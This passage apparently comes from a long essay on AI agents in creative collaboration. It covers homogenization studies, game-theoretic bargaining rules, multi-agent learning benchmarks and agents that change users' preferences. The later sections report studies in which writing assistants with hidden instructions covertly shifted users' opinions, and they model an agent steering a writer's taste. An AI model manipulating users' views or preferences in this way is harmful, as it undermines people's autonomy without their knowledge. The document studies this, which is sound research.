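So far the possible conflicts have been between a person and an agent, or a person and the company behind it. Doshi and Hauser (2024) described a conflict among users. In their experiment, 293 people wrote eight-sentence stories. Some worked alone, while others could see up to five short story ideas from a model, as they and their co-authors explain in *The Hidden Cost of AI-Assisted Creativity* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East). The ideas, which came from GPT-4, made individual stories more creative but also more similar to each other.

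An invented example shows how AI use that benefits each person individually can leave everyone worse off. Ten songwriters sell to the same listeners. When one of them uses AI, her own song improves by 3 points, but the ten songs become more alike, which lowers every songwriter's result by 0.4 points, including hers. Whatever the others do, she gains 3 − 0.4 = 2.6 points by using it. If all ten use it, each gains 3 points and loses 10 × 0.4 = 4, ending up 1 point worse off than if nobody had used it. Giving each songwriter an agent that perfectly shared her aims wouldn't help, because using it would still be in her interest.

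If the loss were 0.2 instead of 0.4, everyone would end up 1 point ahead and there would be no dilemma. The experiments don't show which case is closer to reality, because they measure how similar the texts are but not how much readers or writers lose from that similarity.

Later studies largely confirm the loss of variety, although its size is uncertain. Holzner and colleagues estimated it at g = −0.86, but from only six effect sizes, two of them from Doshi and Hauser's own paper. *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) draws on 61 effect sizes from 19 studies and describes the loss as small but statistically significant. The conference version, *Generative AI makes creative output more homogeneous* (2026), reports d = 0.334 and argues that a loss that is hard to notice in one group of stories could still matter when very many people use similar systems.

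The improvement in individual work is less dependable. In Maier and colleagues' trials, suggestions were the closest equivalent to Doshi and Hauser's story ideas, and they didn't significantly improve quality in either trial. The one-step rewrite reproduced the trade-off in the first trial, producing ideas that were better but more alike than those of people without AI. Questions improved quality without making ideas more alike. The trade-off is therefore common, but using a language model doesn't always cause it.

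*What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) collected 427 stories involving 333 people. Stories that people wrote alone were varied but got low scores for creativity, while stories by AI alone were less varied but scored higher. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) proposes giving the AI a range of personas so that its users don't all receive advice from the same point of view. This addresses similarity across users' work, which is hard for one user to prevent. A songwriter can ask her own agent for something unusual, but she can't see what it is offering everyone else.

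### Newer models and professional artists

Penn State used GPT-4o, Maier and colleagues used a version of GPT-4.1 from April 2025, and Doshi and Hauser used GPT-4. All three models are well behind those available at the end of 2026. Their comparisons of quality are the results most likely to have changed. *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity* reports that teams of language models beat human teams by d = 1.50 on six problem-solving tasks, mostly because their ideas were more novel. *AI-AI co-creation outperforms human pairs in creative tasks* (2026) also reports that pairs of models did better than pairs of people. If a model can now write a much better verse than its user, the model-led mode may have a larger advantage than it had in 2025. But a stronger model might also ask better questions.

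Better models don't necessarily help people more. In Holzner and colleagues' review, studies using GPT-3.5 showed larger benefits from collaboration than studies using GPT-4, although GPT-4 was more creative alone. Differences in tasks and participants could explain this, but it is a reason not to judge a model's usefulness to a songwriter by how well it scores alone.

There is less reason to expect people's sense of ownership to recover. People in the one-step group felt less ownership of ideas that the model had improved, so still better writing from the model wouldn't obviously make the ideas feel more like theirs. The loss of variety could grow or shrink, depending on how developers train the models and whether millions of people use the same few models.

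Most of these experiments tested members of the public or students on tasks that anyone can attempt, so the results may not apply to professionals. The academic and business samples in Holzner and colleagues' review may have gained little because they already had the skills that AI supplied. But the 2026 review by Vaccaro and colleagues found that people recruited from online work platforms benefited less than other participants, so the least specialized people don't always gain most. Experts may also lose more of their sense of ownership and agency than novices do, as they did in a study by He that Carson and colleagues cite. The same may be true of the musicians who enjoyed playing with a live accompanist but rated their control over it much lower.

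Length of use may matter as much as expertise. Maier and colleagues' participants each developed one idea, and the Penn State pairs spent a few minutes on each object. Carson and colleagues covered longer projects but relied on people's memories of them. The question mode was also the most tiring in the first trial, at 60 out of 100 compared with 41 for the model-led mode. Someone who is happy to answer questions about one car camera may lose patience by the tenth verse of an album. People may also get better at asking themselves those questions and then need a different kind of help from the agent.

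## Is there a best joint action when both sets of preferences are fixed?

The experiments on who should lead compared ways of working by quality, variety and ownership, and none came first on all three. The songwriter and her accompanist have a similar difficulty within a single session if they rank the possible verses differently. If both rankings are fixed from the start, the kind of game they are playing determines whether one joint action (her action combined with the agent's) is better than all the others.

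### Shared and opposed interests

A common-interest game with a finite number of joint actions always has a best joint action. Both players rank the outcomes in the same order, so an outcome that is best for one is also best for the other. In an assistance game, the person and the agent likewise share one expected return, and some pair of policies maximizes it.

Several joint actions may tie for best, however. *From Optimality to Equilibrium*, a lecture on game theory, uses the example of two drivers approaching each other in a country without traffic rules. They pass safely if both keep left or both keep right, but if each picks a side at random, half the time one will keep left and the other right. Because the two safe options are equally good, the drivers need a convention to choose between them.

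Coordination can also fail when a single outcome is best for everyone. In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, while either can catch a hare alone. Both prefer the stag, but a hunter who waits for it while the other chases a hare gets nothing. In *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), six language models played this game, and GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 regularly failed to settle on the stag.

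A finite two-player zero-sum game has no outcome that is best for both players, but it has a minimax value, which is both the highest average payoff one player can guarantee and the lowest average the other can hold them to. In the zero-sum version of Schelling's train story, suppose Holmes gains 1 if he and Moriarty get off at different stations and loses 1 if they get off at the same one. Holmes can guarantee himself an average of 0 by tossing a fair coin to choose between the two stations. Moriarty can hold him to 0 in the same way, so the game's value is 0.

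Dafoe and colleagues list several reasons why these games are easier to analyse than most. The minimax solution is also a Nash equilibrium, so neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy. A computer can find a solution efficiently, and when there are several, they are interchangeable. If Holmes and Moriarty each have two optimal strategies, any pairing of them is also a solution.

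A minimax strategy protects a player against a clever opponent but doesn't fully exploit a weak one. *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?* (Shoham, Powers and Grenager, 2006) illustrates this with rock-paper-scissors. In the game's only equilibrium, both players choose each throw at random with equal probability, yet players who do this never win the championships. The winner of the 2005 tournament in Toronto said he tried to read his opponents' minds.

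### Equilibrium and efficiency

Mixed-motive games have no shared ranking of outcomes and no single value. Pant and Yu (2026) explain in *Coopetition-Gym v1* that cooperative problems reduce to finding the best joint policy and competitive ones to minimax, but mixed-motive problems reduce to neither. *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes each agent in such a game as balancing self-interest against collective welfare, but this description doesn't specify how to weight the two.

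Game theorists therefore use two less demanding tests. They ask whether the joint action is a Nash equilibrium and whether its outcome is Pareto-efficient, which means that no other outcome would be better for one player without being worse for the other.

An outcome can be an equilibrium without being Pareto-efficient, or the reverse. In the version of the prisoner's dilemma that Tewolde and colleagues used, two players who cooperate get 2 each and two who defect get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Defecting always earns a player 1 more, whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is for both to defect. That is also the only one of the four outcomes that isn't Pareto-efficient, since both players would be better off if they both cooperated.

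In the songwriter's game, the two outcomes where she and the agent choose the same harmony pass both tests. As before, neither knows what the other will choose. If both choose strange harmony, she gets 3 and the agent gets 1, and if both choose familiar harmony, these payoffs are reversed. If they choose differently, neither gets anything. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham teach this structure as the Battle of the Sexes in *Game Theory Course*.

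Each match is an equilibrium, because a player who switched alone would cause a clash and drop to 0. In a third equilibrium, both choose at random. Let q be the probability that the agent plays strange chords. The songwriter then expects 3q from a strange melody and 1 − q from a familiar one. She is willing to choose at random only if these are equal, which requires q = 1/4. Likewise, the agent is willing to choose at random only if she sings a strange melody with probability 3/4.

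They both choose strange with probability 3/4 × 1/4 = 3/16, and both choose familiar with the same probability. So they match only 3/8 of the time, and each has an expected payoff of 0.75. Each would get at least 1 from any match, so this equilibrium is worse for both than agreeing on either option.

The songwriter could also guarantee an average of 0.75 without knowing what the agent will do. If she sings a strange melody one time in four, she averages 3 × 1/4 = 0.75 against strange chords and 1 × 3/4 = 0.75 against familiar ones. Her reasoning about the agent therefore did not improve her average.

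The random equilibrium fails the efficiency test and a clash fails the equilibrium test, but both matches pass both tests, so the tests give no basis for choosing between them. Unlike equilibria in a zero-sum game, these equilibria are not interchangeable. If she follows the strange equilibrium and the agent follows the familiar one, they clash.

A coin toss that both can see would prevent this. They could agree to choose strange harmony on heads and familiar harmony on tails, giving each an expected payoff of 2. Neither has a reason to break the agreement once the coin has landed, because doing so would cause a clash.

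### Who goes first

The pair would also avoid clashing if one chose first and the other heard the choice. The second player then does better by following than by clashing, so whoever goes first gets 3 instead of 1.

In this game, whoever moves first therefore decides the harmony. If a designer lets the agent open every verse, the song will have familiar chords, even if the software has a separate setting for style. This holds only if the first player can't take the choice back and the second can't undo it. If the songwriter can delete the agent's opening and record her own melody, her authority over the recording cancels the agent's advantage.

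Going first isn't always helpful. Holmes would lose if Moriarty could see which station he had chosen. In other games, both players gain when one of them commits. Shoham and colleagues give an example with abstract moves, which fits a songwriter who sings either a sparse or a busy melody over an agent that plays either simple chords or a countermelody:

| | Agent: simple chords | Agent: countermelody |
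|---|---|---|
| Songwriter: sparse | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |
| Songwriter: busy | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |

The busy melody gives the singer 1 more than the sparse one, whatever the agent plays. But if she sings it every time, an agent that learns from experience will settle on simple chords, and she will get 2. If she keeps singing the sparse melody, the agent will learn to play the countermelody, which gives her 3 and the agent 2 instead of 1. She therefore does better over the session by repeating the sparse melody, even though it looks like a mistake in each verse. Shoham and colleagues conclude that when a partner is also adapting, we can't separate learning from teaching.

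### Rules for a fair bargain

If neither player has the right to go first, they need another way to choose between the matches. In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) asked what two rational people should expect when they can collaborate for mutual benefit in more than one way. He noted that game theory had until then worked out a game's value to its players only for two-person zero-sum games. He assumed that the two people know each other's tastes and bargain equally well, and he allowed them to agree on a lottery between two outcomes.

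Suppose the songwriter and the agent agree on strange harmony with probability p and familiar harmony otherwise. She then expects 3p + (1 − p) = 1 + 2p, and the agent expects p + 3(1 − p) = 3 − 2p. Each player's gain is this payoff minus whatever they would get if the two failed to agree. Four well-known rules choose p as follows:

- The utilitarian rule makes the sum of the payoffs as large as possible.
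- The egalitarian rule makes the smaller of the two gains as large as possible.
- Nash's rule makes the product of the two gains as large as possible.
- The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, from Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, gives each player the same fraction of the most they could have gained.

The table shows the probability of strange harmony under each rule. In the first two columns, both players get nothing if they fail to agree. In the last column, the songwriter can earn 1.5 by working alone.

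| Rule | Original payoffs | Agent's units doubled | Songwriter has 1.5 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Any | 0 | Any |
| Egalitarian | 1/2 | 5/6 | 7/8 |
| Nash | 1/2 | 1/2 | 7/8 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.72 |

With the original payoffs, the two players' expected payoffs sum to 4 under every lottery, so the utilitarian rule ranks them all equally. A fair coin flip is best under the other three rules and gives each player an expected payoff of 2.

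Doubling the agent's points doesn't change how it behaves. But the sum is now 3 + 2 = 5 for strange harmony and 1 + 6 = 7 for familiar harmony, so the utilitarian rule always chooses familiar harmony. The egalitarian rule shifts toward strange harmony, because the agent now needs less familiar harmony to reach the same number of points. A developer could change either rule's answer just by rescaling the agent's reward.

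Nash's rule avoids this problem because doubling one player's gains doubles every product, so the same lottery still has the largest product. In one of his examples, Bill and Jack barter without money. Under the rule, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in exchange for a pen, a toy and a knife. By their own valuations, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5. Nash regarded the scales as arbitrary, so Bill's 12 isn't necessarily a bigger improvement than Jack's 5, even though the trade may look unfair to Jack.

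The songwriter's bargaining position improves if she can get 1.5 alone while the agent still gets nothing without her. Nash's rule then maximizes (2p − 0.5) × (3 − 2p), which gives p = 7/8. She expects 2.75 and the agent 1.25, so each gains 1.25 over working alone. A pair with eight verses to write could make seven of them strange instead of choosing at random for each verse.

The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives each party the same fraction of their largest possible gain. She could gain at most 1.5, by getting strange harmony every time. The agent could gain at most 2.5, because she would refuse any lottery worth less to her than working alone. Setting (2p − 0.5)/1.5 equal to (3 − 2p)/2.5 gives p ≈ 0.72, and each then gets 62.5% of their maximum.

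Her alternative also weakens the agent's advantage from going first. If it commits to familiar chords, which are worth only 1 to her, she will leave and write the verse alone. She also has a reason to exaggerate how well she works alone. If her alternative is worth d, Nash's rule sets the probability of strange harmony at p = 1/2 + d/4, up to a maximum of 1. Persuading the agent that d is 0.4 higher therefore makes strange harmony 10 percentage points more likely.

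### The axiom that separates two of the rules

Nash's rule and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule both ignore units, treat the players alike and choose a Pareto-efficient outcome. They differ on one further axiom. Nash required independence of irrelevant alternatives, so removing options the players wouldn't have chosen must not change the agreement.

Suppose the songwriter can still get 1.5 alone but refuses any lottery that makes strange harmony less likely than familiar. Nash's rule still gives strange harmony a 7/8 chance, because that lottery is still available. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, the chance rises from 0.72 to about 0.79, because the agent's largest possible gain has fallen from 2.5 to 2. Nash argued that if two rational people consider an agreement fair, they should be willing to rule out some of the alternatives without changing their minds.

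Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced this axiom with monotonicity. Suppose new options increase the most one player could get for any given payoff to the other, while the other's best possible payoff stays the same. Under monotonicity, the first player must not end up with less.

Nash's rule can violate monotonicity, meaning that one party can end up worse off when its opportunities improve. Suppose the pair can choose a version of the song worth 10 to the songwriter and nothing to the agent, one worth nothing to her and 10 to the agent, a compromise worth 7.5 to each, or any lottery over these. If both get nothing without an agreement, they choose the compromise under Nash's rule. If they then discover a version worth 10 to her and 7 to the agent, they switch to it because 10 × 7 is more than 7.5 × 7.5, and the agent loses 0.5. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, they would choose a lottery between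 the new version and the agent's favourite, worth about 7.7 to each on average.

Each axiom is plausible, and I know of no neutral fact about the song that would settle which is right.

Rules do exclude some agreements, though. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) describes a game with two Pareto-efficient equilibria, one worth 15 and 10 to the players and the other worth 1 and 11. No rule that treats the players impartially would choose the second.

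Closer cases are harder. In another of their games, one match is worth 4 to one player and 1 to the other, while the second match is worth 2 to each. Under the utilitarian rule, the players choose the first match. Under the egalitarian rule, they choose the second, and under Nash's rule, they toss a fair coin. If two companies separately train agents on different rules, each agent may act on a reasonable idea of fairness and still clash with the other.

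Stastny and colleagues tested this with simulated agents playing repeated games. In the prisoner's dilemma, which has one obvious way to cooperate, agents from separate training runs usually still cooperated. In games with several reasonable agreements, separately trained agents did slightly worse when they followed the same rule and much worse when they followed different ones.

The researchers then gave each agent a set of acceptable rules and let it pick again whenever its partner seemed to be following a different one. Coordination now failed only when the two sets had no rule in common. But a flexible agent paired with a stubborn one ended up following the stubborn one's rule, so the agents were now competing over which rule to follow instead of over the outcome.

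### What should a learning agent achieve?

If a mixed-motive game has no agreed best outcome, it isn't clear what an agent should learn to do in it. Shoham and colleagues raised this problem for their whole field. Learning methods had done well in zero-sum games and in games with a common payoff, but less well elsewhere. Many researchers measured success by whether the players' choices converged to a Nash equilibrium, which Shoham and colleagues considered poorly motivated as a goal in itself. In the songwriter's game, two learners that converged to the random equilibrium would pass this test even though they would clash five times in eight.

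They found five coherent aims in the research, each with its own measure of success:

| Aim | Success |
|---|---|
| Compute a property of the game | Finding an equilibrium, for example |
| Describe how people or other natural agents learn | Matching their behaviour |
| Find learning rules that are in equilibrium | Neither player gains by changing rule |
| Control a team with a common payoff | A high payoff for the team |
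| Design one agent for a given range of partners | A high payoff for that agent |

An accompanist that shares the songwriter's reward fits the fourth aim. One with a different reward fits the fifth, but its success at that aim may be bad for her. If it always plays familiar chords and she gives in, it gets its maximum reward of 3 for every verse.

Another popular standard, called no regret, is flawed because it ignores how the partner would have responded to different actions. It requires a player to do at least as well, over a long series, as the best single action would have done against the choices the partner actually made. A songwriter who sings sparsely, and has thereby taught her agent to play countermelodies, fails this test because a busy melody would have earned her 4 instead of 3 against those same countermelodies. But the agent would have stopped playing them if she had sung that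 way.

Powers and Shoham had earlier proposed a more demanding standard. An agent should do nearly as well as possible against a chosen class of partners, never do much worse than it could guarantee against anyone, and do well with copies of itself. For the accompanist, the guarantee is 0.75 per verse. The designers still have to choose the class of partners, which means deciding what songwriters are like.

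Two replies to the article argued for a wider view of the field. Stone (2007), in *Multiagent learning is not the answer. It is the question*, praised its account of the open problems but thought game theory could not usefully describe the whole field. *What evolutionary game theory tells us about multiagent learning* (2007) agreed with much of the article but called the field's central concerns rather narrow.

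### How recent benchmarks define success

Benchmarks from 2026 still define success in different ways. Tewolde and colleagues write that in games like theirs, one can measure an agent's performance only relative to a population of other agents. They report each model's average payoff against an equal mix of six models, then its payoff after a simulated evolution in which successful models become more common. They also rank the models with a method designed for games that aren't zero-sum.

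The choice of population can change the result. In one group game, Qwen3-30B did second best in the equal mix of models and second worst after the simulated evolution. Its payoff had depended partly on models that were no longer common.

Tewolde and colleagues compared games by setting the payoff at 0 if everyone defects and 1 if everyone cooperates. The models averaged 0.07 with no help, 0.59 when they repeated the game with the same partner, and 0.80 when they could sign binding contracts to pay each other. Tewolde and colleagues also proved that these arrangements can sustain any outcome that every player prefers to some equilibrium of the original game, although bad equilibria remain possible.

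Their scale works because each of their main games has an obvious cooperative outcome to put at 1, but the songwriter's game has two candidates. Both players prefer either match to the random equilibrium, so the theorem supports the strange harmony and the familiar one equally. Contracts would also be hard to use here because players often have no way to transfer what they value, as Tewolde and colleagues acknowledge.

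Pant and Yu instead measure how far an agent's return is above or below that of a reference policy:

gap = (agent's return − reference return) / |reference return| × 100%

Depending on the environment, the reference may be a Nash equilibrium or the outcome with the highest total payoff. Either can be ambiguous in the songwriter's game. If she averages 2 with a fair coin, her payoff is 33% below what she gets in the strange equilibrium, 100% above the familiar one and 167% above the random one. Total payoff doesn't identify a single reference either, because it is the same for both matches.

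They also train each algorithm with three kinds of reward: its own payoff, its own payoff plus a weighted share of its partners', and the average payoff of the group. Each reward produces a separate ranking of the algorithms, which makes it easier to tell whether an algorithm is good in general or only under one definition of success.

In *M3-BENCH*, Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026) assess behaviour, reasoning and communication separately in 24 mixed-motive games instead of giving a single score, and say they don't intend to show that higher scores are always better. On the hardest games, GPT-5 pro averaged 82 for behaviour, 92 for reasoning and 67 for communication. A songwriter who wants an agent to explain its choices might care most about the communication score, while the behaviour score would matter more during a live take.

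### Should only the person's payoff count?

The songwriter might reasonably ask why she should bargain with her own software. Nothing is good or bad for the agent, so its reward has no moral weight against her satisfaction. If only her payoff counts, strange harmony is the best joint action, because it gives her 3 and no other joint action gives her more than 1.

Research on AI alignment usually gives the person this kind of priority. Dafoe and colleagues call the relationship "vertical", because one party's preferences take precedence. They contrast it with "horizontal" coordination among several parties whose preferences all count. Their own field, cooperative AI, focuses on horizontal coordination and takes the parties' basic preferences as given.

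If the developers can give the agent the songwriter's payoffs, both players get 3 for strange harmony, 1 for familiar harmony and nothing for a clash, so strange harmony is the one best joint action. Familiar harmony is still an equilibrium, since neither player would gain by switching alone, but a single message from the songwriter would be enough to move them both to strange harmony. The reply therefore succeeds when someone can redesign the agent and the agent serves one person whose preferences are settled.

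A songwriter usually can't redesign her software, so she has to choose her part in response to the policy it already has. If the agent plays strange chords 30% of the time regardless of what she does, a strange melody gives her 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 on average and a familiar one gives her 0.7. She should sing the strange melody, but she will average much less than 3. If the agent always plays familiar chords, the most she can get with it is 1, so she would do better working alone, which gives her 1.5.

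In these cases the person still has a best choice, but it is the best response to a particular agent rather than the best joint action. If the agent also adapts to her, she has to consider what it will learn from each of her choices. To do that she needs to know its reward, whether or not that reward matters morally.

Conflict can also persist when one organisation governs all the agents. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, warn that such agents can still produce a worse result for everyone by pursuing individually rational objectives. For example, a company might reward one agent for a prominent piano part and another for prominent drums. Each agent would keep making its part louder, and the songwriter would have trouble hearing herself.

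The reply also doesn't cover cases where several people share the work. Suppose the songwriter is writing with a singer who prefers familiar harmony, and an obedient agent will play whatever the two choose. If they can't agree, they record nothing. The original table then applies again, with the singer's payoffs in place of the agent's, and now both sets of payoffs matter morally.

Doubling the second player's units could now mean that the harmony matters twice as much to the singer, which might be true. The utilitarian and egalitarian rules need comparisons of this kind, but Nash's rule and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule don't.

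Those two rules have a different drawback. If the songwriter could earn 1.5 alone and the singer nothing, Nash's rule would give the songwriter her preferred harmony seven times in eight. That may be a good prediction of what they would agree on, but it is much less clearly fair, because the singer gets less only for having no alternative. The agent can't avoid the issue by obeying, since it needs a rule for whom to obey. If it follows whoever plays first, the faster of the two will choose the harmony.

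## Is there a best joint action when the goal takes shape during the work?

The bargaining rules for fixed preferences all start from a list of payoffs. The songwriter in the first example attached no payoff to a minor chord until the agent played one, so even a perfectly obedient agent would have had no preference of hers to follow in deciding whether to play it.

Design theorists have long regarded it as normal for a goal to take shape during the work. In 1973, the planning theorists Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber described "wicked" problems, which nobody can state fully in advance because how people understand the problem depends on the solution they have in mind. Such problems also have no natural end, so planners stop when they run out of time, money or patience. Rittel and Webber were writing about public policy, where mistakes such as a badly placed motorway are hard to undo. A songwriter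 can easily delete a bad verse, but she also has no test for when the song is finished.

Donald Schön's *The Reflective Practitioner* (1983) explains how people work under these conditions. They make a move, notice something they didn't expect, and revise their aim as well as their next move. Schön called this reflection in action. In his best-known example, an architecture student can't fit a school onto an awkward slope. Her teacher sketches a different layout, and a gallery that had seemed a minor feature turns out to be central to the design. Kees Dorst and Nigel Cross observed a similar process in 2001 when they recorded experienced industrial designers working on a litter system for trains. The designers developed the problem and the solution together instead of settling the problem first. A partial solution changed their view of the problem, which suggested another solution.

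An agent in such a session has to track a goal that may exist only in a conversation or a half-finished sketch. Shi, Quek and colleagues (2026) studied this in *DuoSketch* with 12 pairs of people in Singapore, who designed a portable product for commuters. The partners shared a drawing canvas and a live transcript of their discussion, but each had their own chatbot. A third of the way through the joint work, the researchers added a new requirement, such as a change in the weather or the mode of transport.

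In eight of the 12 pairs, the AI's output missed a meaning that the partners had established between themselves. One pair decided to put a hub at every other bus stop, so that each hub would also serve the neighbouring stops. One partner sent the AI their diagram without the transcript or an explanation, and the AI described hubs at train stations and left out the spacing rule. The AI's output omitted agreed changes in only two pairs, both in the final phase. In one case, the AI put back solar panels the pair had removed from their sketch. Each request included the whole earlier conversation with that chatbot, so the AI may have given the old panels more weight than the new drawing.

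Better communication could fix these failures, because the pairs already knew what they meant. Five pairs had a different problem. They couldn't tell whether an AI's proposal served their purpose. One chatbot suggested a pouch with a screen that counted down to the next train. The partners found the screen odd, discussed it, and decided that it should appear only near a platform. They formed that requirement while judging the suggestion, so no earlier question could have revealed it. The study didn't compare the AI with a human assistant, who might have missed some of the same things.

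### When the agent changes the standard

In an assistance game, the agent doesn't know what the person wants, but what she wants stays fixed. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop that assumption. In their model, θ stands for everything about the person that affects her evaluations, including her beliefs and moods. When the work is in state s and the agent takes action a, both can change:

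T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) = the probability that the next state is s′ and the person's next standard is θ′

Each θ has its own reward function, so an action that is good by her current standard may be bad by the one she has tomorrow. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no policy is optimal under every θ that could arise.

Suppose a writer would write a tragedy if left to herself. An agent could steer her towards comedy instead, which would also change her taste. The table shows how she values each story.

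| | Tragedy | Comedy |
|---|---|---|
| Her earlier self | 1 | 0 |
| Her later self, if steered | 0 | 2 |

The writer's earlier self prefers that the agent leave her alone, and her later self prefers that it steer her. No policy is best for both, so the case is ambiguous. The ambiguity depends on the steered writer valuing the tragedy she never wrote at 0. If she valued it at 3, she would enjoy her comedy but wish she had written the tragedy, and both selves would agree that the agent should have left her alone.

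An agent needs some rule for choosing whose valuation counts. Suppose a writer will produce three stories, either all tragedies or all comedies, and her taste will change after the first comedy.

| Rule | Left alone | Steered | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her initial self judges every story | 3 | 0 | Leave alone |
| Her final self judges every story | 3 | 6 | Steer |
| The self who starts each story judges it | 3 | 0 + 2 + 2 = 4 | Steer |
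| Her present self judges the next story only | 1 | 0 | Leave alone |

With only two stories, the third rule would give a tie at 2, so the verdict can depend on how far ahead the agent plans. But planning only one step ahead doesn't always prevent unwanted influence. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which benefits a website immediately but later loses it the trust of its users.

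The calculation for her final self also assumes that a point is worth the same to both selves. If the later self's numbers were 60% smaller, three comedies would be worth 2.4 and steering would no longer score highest. Nash's bargaining rule avoids this problem between two people because its result doesn't depend on the units each person uses. It doesn't transfer easily to two selves, because the later self can't take part in the bargain and will exist only if the agent steers.

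Trusting a person's initial self can harm that person. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but becoming one would make him hate it. An agent loyal to his initial self would push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he became. They also consider a cautious rule that allows influence only if every possible self would find the result at least as good as if the agent had done nothing. The writer's earlier self would object to the comedy, so the agent would have to leave her alone. Nor could an accompanist introduce a style that the songwriter would have valued less beforehand, even if she would come to love it. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules and find that each either permits influence people may not want or is too cautious to be much use.

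We also can't tell from the numbers whether the steering was wrong. The table would be the same for a writer whom the agent flattered into telling easy jokes and for one who had always believed she wasn't funny until a suggestion proved otherwise, though most people would judge these cases differently.

### Do writing assistants change people's minds?

The best evidence that an agent can move θ concerns opinions, not artistic taste. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people in the United States to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote unaided. The others received suggestions from GPT-3 whenever they paused, and hidden instructions made the model argue either that social media is good or that it is bad.

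Independent judges then labelled the sentences. People with the favourable assistant were twice as likely as unaided writers to argue that social media is good, and people with the critical one were twice as likely to argue that it is bad. Both differences were about half a standard deviation (d = 0.5). The assistants had a smaller effect on the beliefs people reported in a later survey, with effect sizes of 0.22 for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one. In that survey, 45% of the favourable group said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the unaided writers.

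The two assistants moved people in opposite directions, so the mere presence of an assistant can't explain the result. Jakesch and colleagues didn't ask for opinions beforehand, since people might have felt bound by their answers. The study therefore can't show how far any one person moved, though random assignment makes the groups comparable on average.

*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) reports two experiments led by Sterling Williams-Ceci at Cornell University. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing, some of them with an assistant whose suggestions favoured it. The assisted writers' opinions ended up nearly half a point closer to the assistant's position, on a five-point scale, than those of unaided writers. Another group read the assistant's arguments as a list before writing, and their opinions shifted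 less. In the second experiment, 1,097 people gave their opinions weeks before writing about one of four topics, including the death penalty and fracking. Those who wrote with a biased assistant moved towards its position, while the unaided writers' opinions didn't change.

Warning people about the bias before or after they wrote made no difference. About three-quarters of those who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. The shift also appeared among the roughly 30% of people in the first experiment who accepted no suggested words. People who reject every suggestion probably disagree with the assistant more often than most, which would tend to hide such a shift rather than produce it.

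Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, offer an explanation. They replayed writing sessions to 19 people who had just used a biased assistant, and asked what they had been thinking. Suggestions often arrived before the writers had finished forming an idea, and the writers switched from working out what they thought to deciding whether they agreed with the assistant. One had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". Another noticed having "deviated from my original neutral stance" but "was fine with it". Some argued against the suggestions, but on a topic the assistant had chosen.

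The researchers also analysed 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment. On average, people with an assistant took about 31% of their text from it but finished only about 7.5% sooner, partly because they spent so long reading suggestions. The topics in the suggestions also carried over into the finished posts. Because the sessions came from the earlier experiment, the analysis helps explain that experiment's result but doesn't replicate it.

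All these assistants were told to take a side. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) gave 55 people an ordinary chatbot for an essay on whether money leads to happiness, while 45 others wrote without one. Among those who had the chatbot generate much of their text, the share of neutral essays was 69% higher than among unaided writers. But people chose how much to use the chatbot, and those with no firm view may have relied on it more. The researchers also classified the positions taken in the essays, which may not match what the writers believed.

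The experiments measured opinions soon after the writing, so they don't show whether the changes last. They also didn't test whether an agent can shift someone's taste in harmony or endings. One guess is that a writer may hold her view on how a story should end less firmly than her view on the death penalty, which would make it easier to change.

### Searching for novelty

Without a fixed goal, an agent could use a method that doesn't need one, such as novelty search. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) tested novelty search on mazes and two-legged walking, and it did better than pursuing the objective directly. In a maze, direct pursuit can leave a robot stuck behind a wall close to the exit.

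Their program scores a candidate by its average distance from its k nearest neighbours among earlier results, as Canaan and colleagues explain:

novelty = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₖ) / k

Suppose stories are rated from 0 (bleakest) to 10 (most farcical), the writer's earlier stories are at 1, 2 and 3, and k is 2. Another tragedy at 2.5 is 0.5 away from each of its two nearest neighbours, so its novelty is 0.5. A comedy at 8 is 5 and 6 away from its two nearest neighbours, so its novelty is the average, 5.5. The comedy scores higher however the writer's preferences change, because the formula doesn't use them.

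The score therefore ranks candidates by how much they differ from earlier work, not by how good they are. The poem generator's random characters could score higher than both stories on some scales. After a few comedies, tragedy would become the novel choice again, although neither kind of story had improved. Someone also has to choose which differences count. If the scale measured sentence length, the tragedy and the comedy might get the same score.

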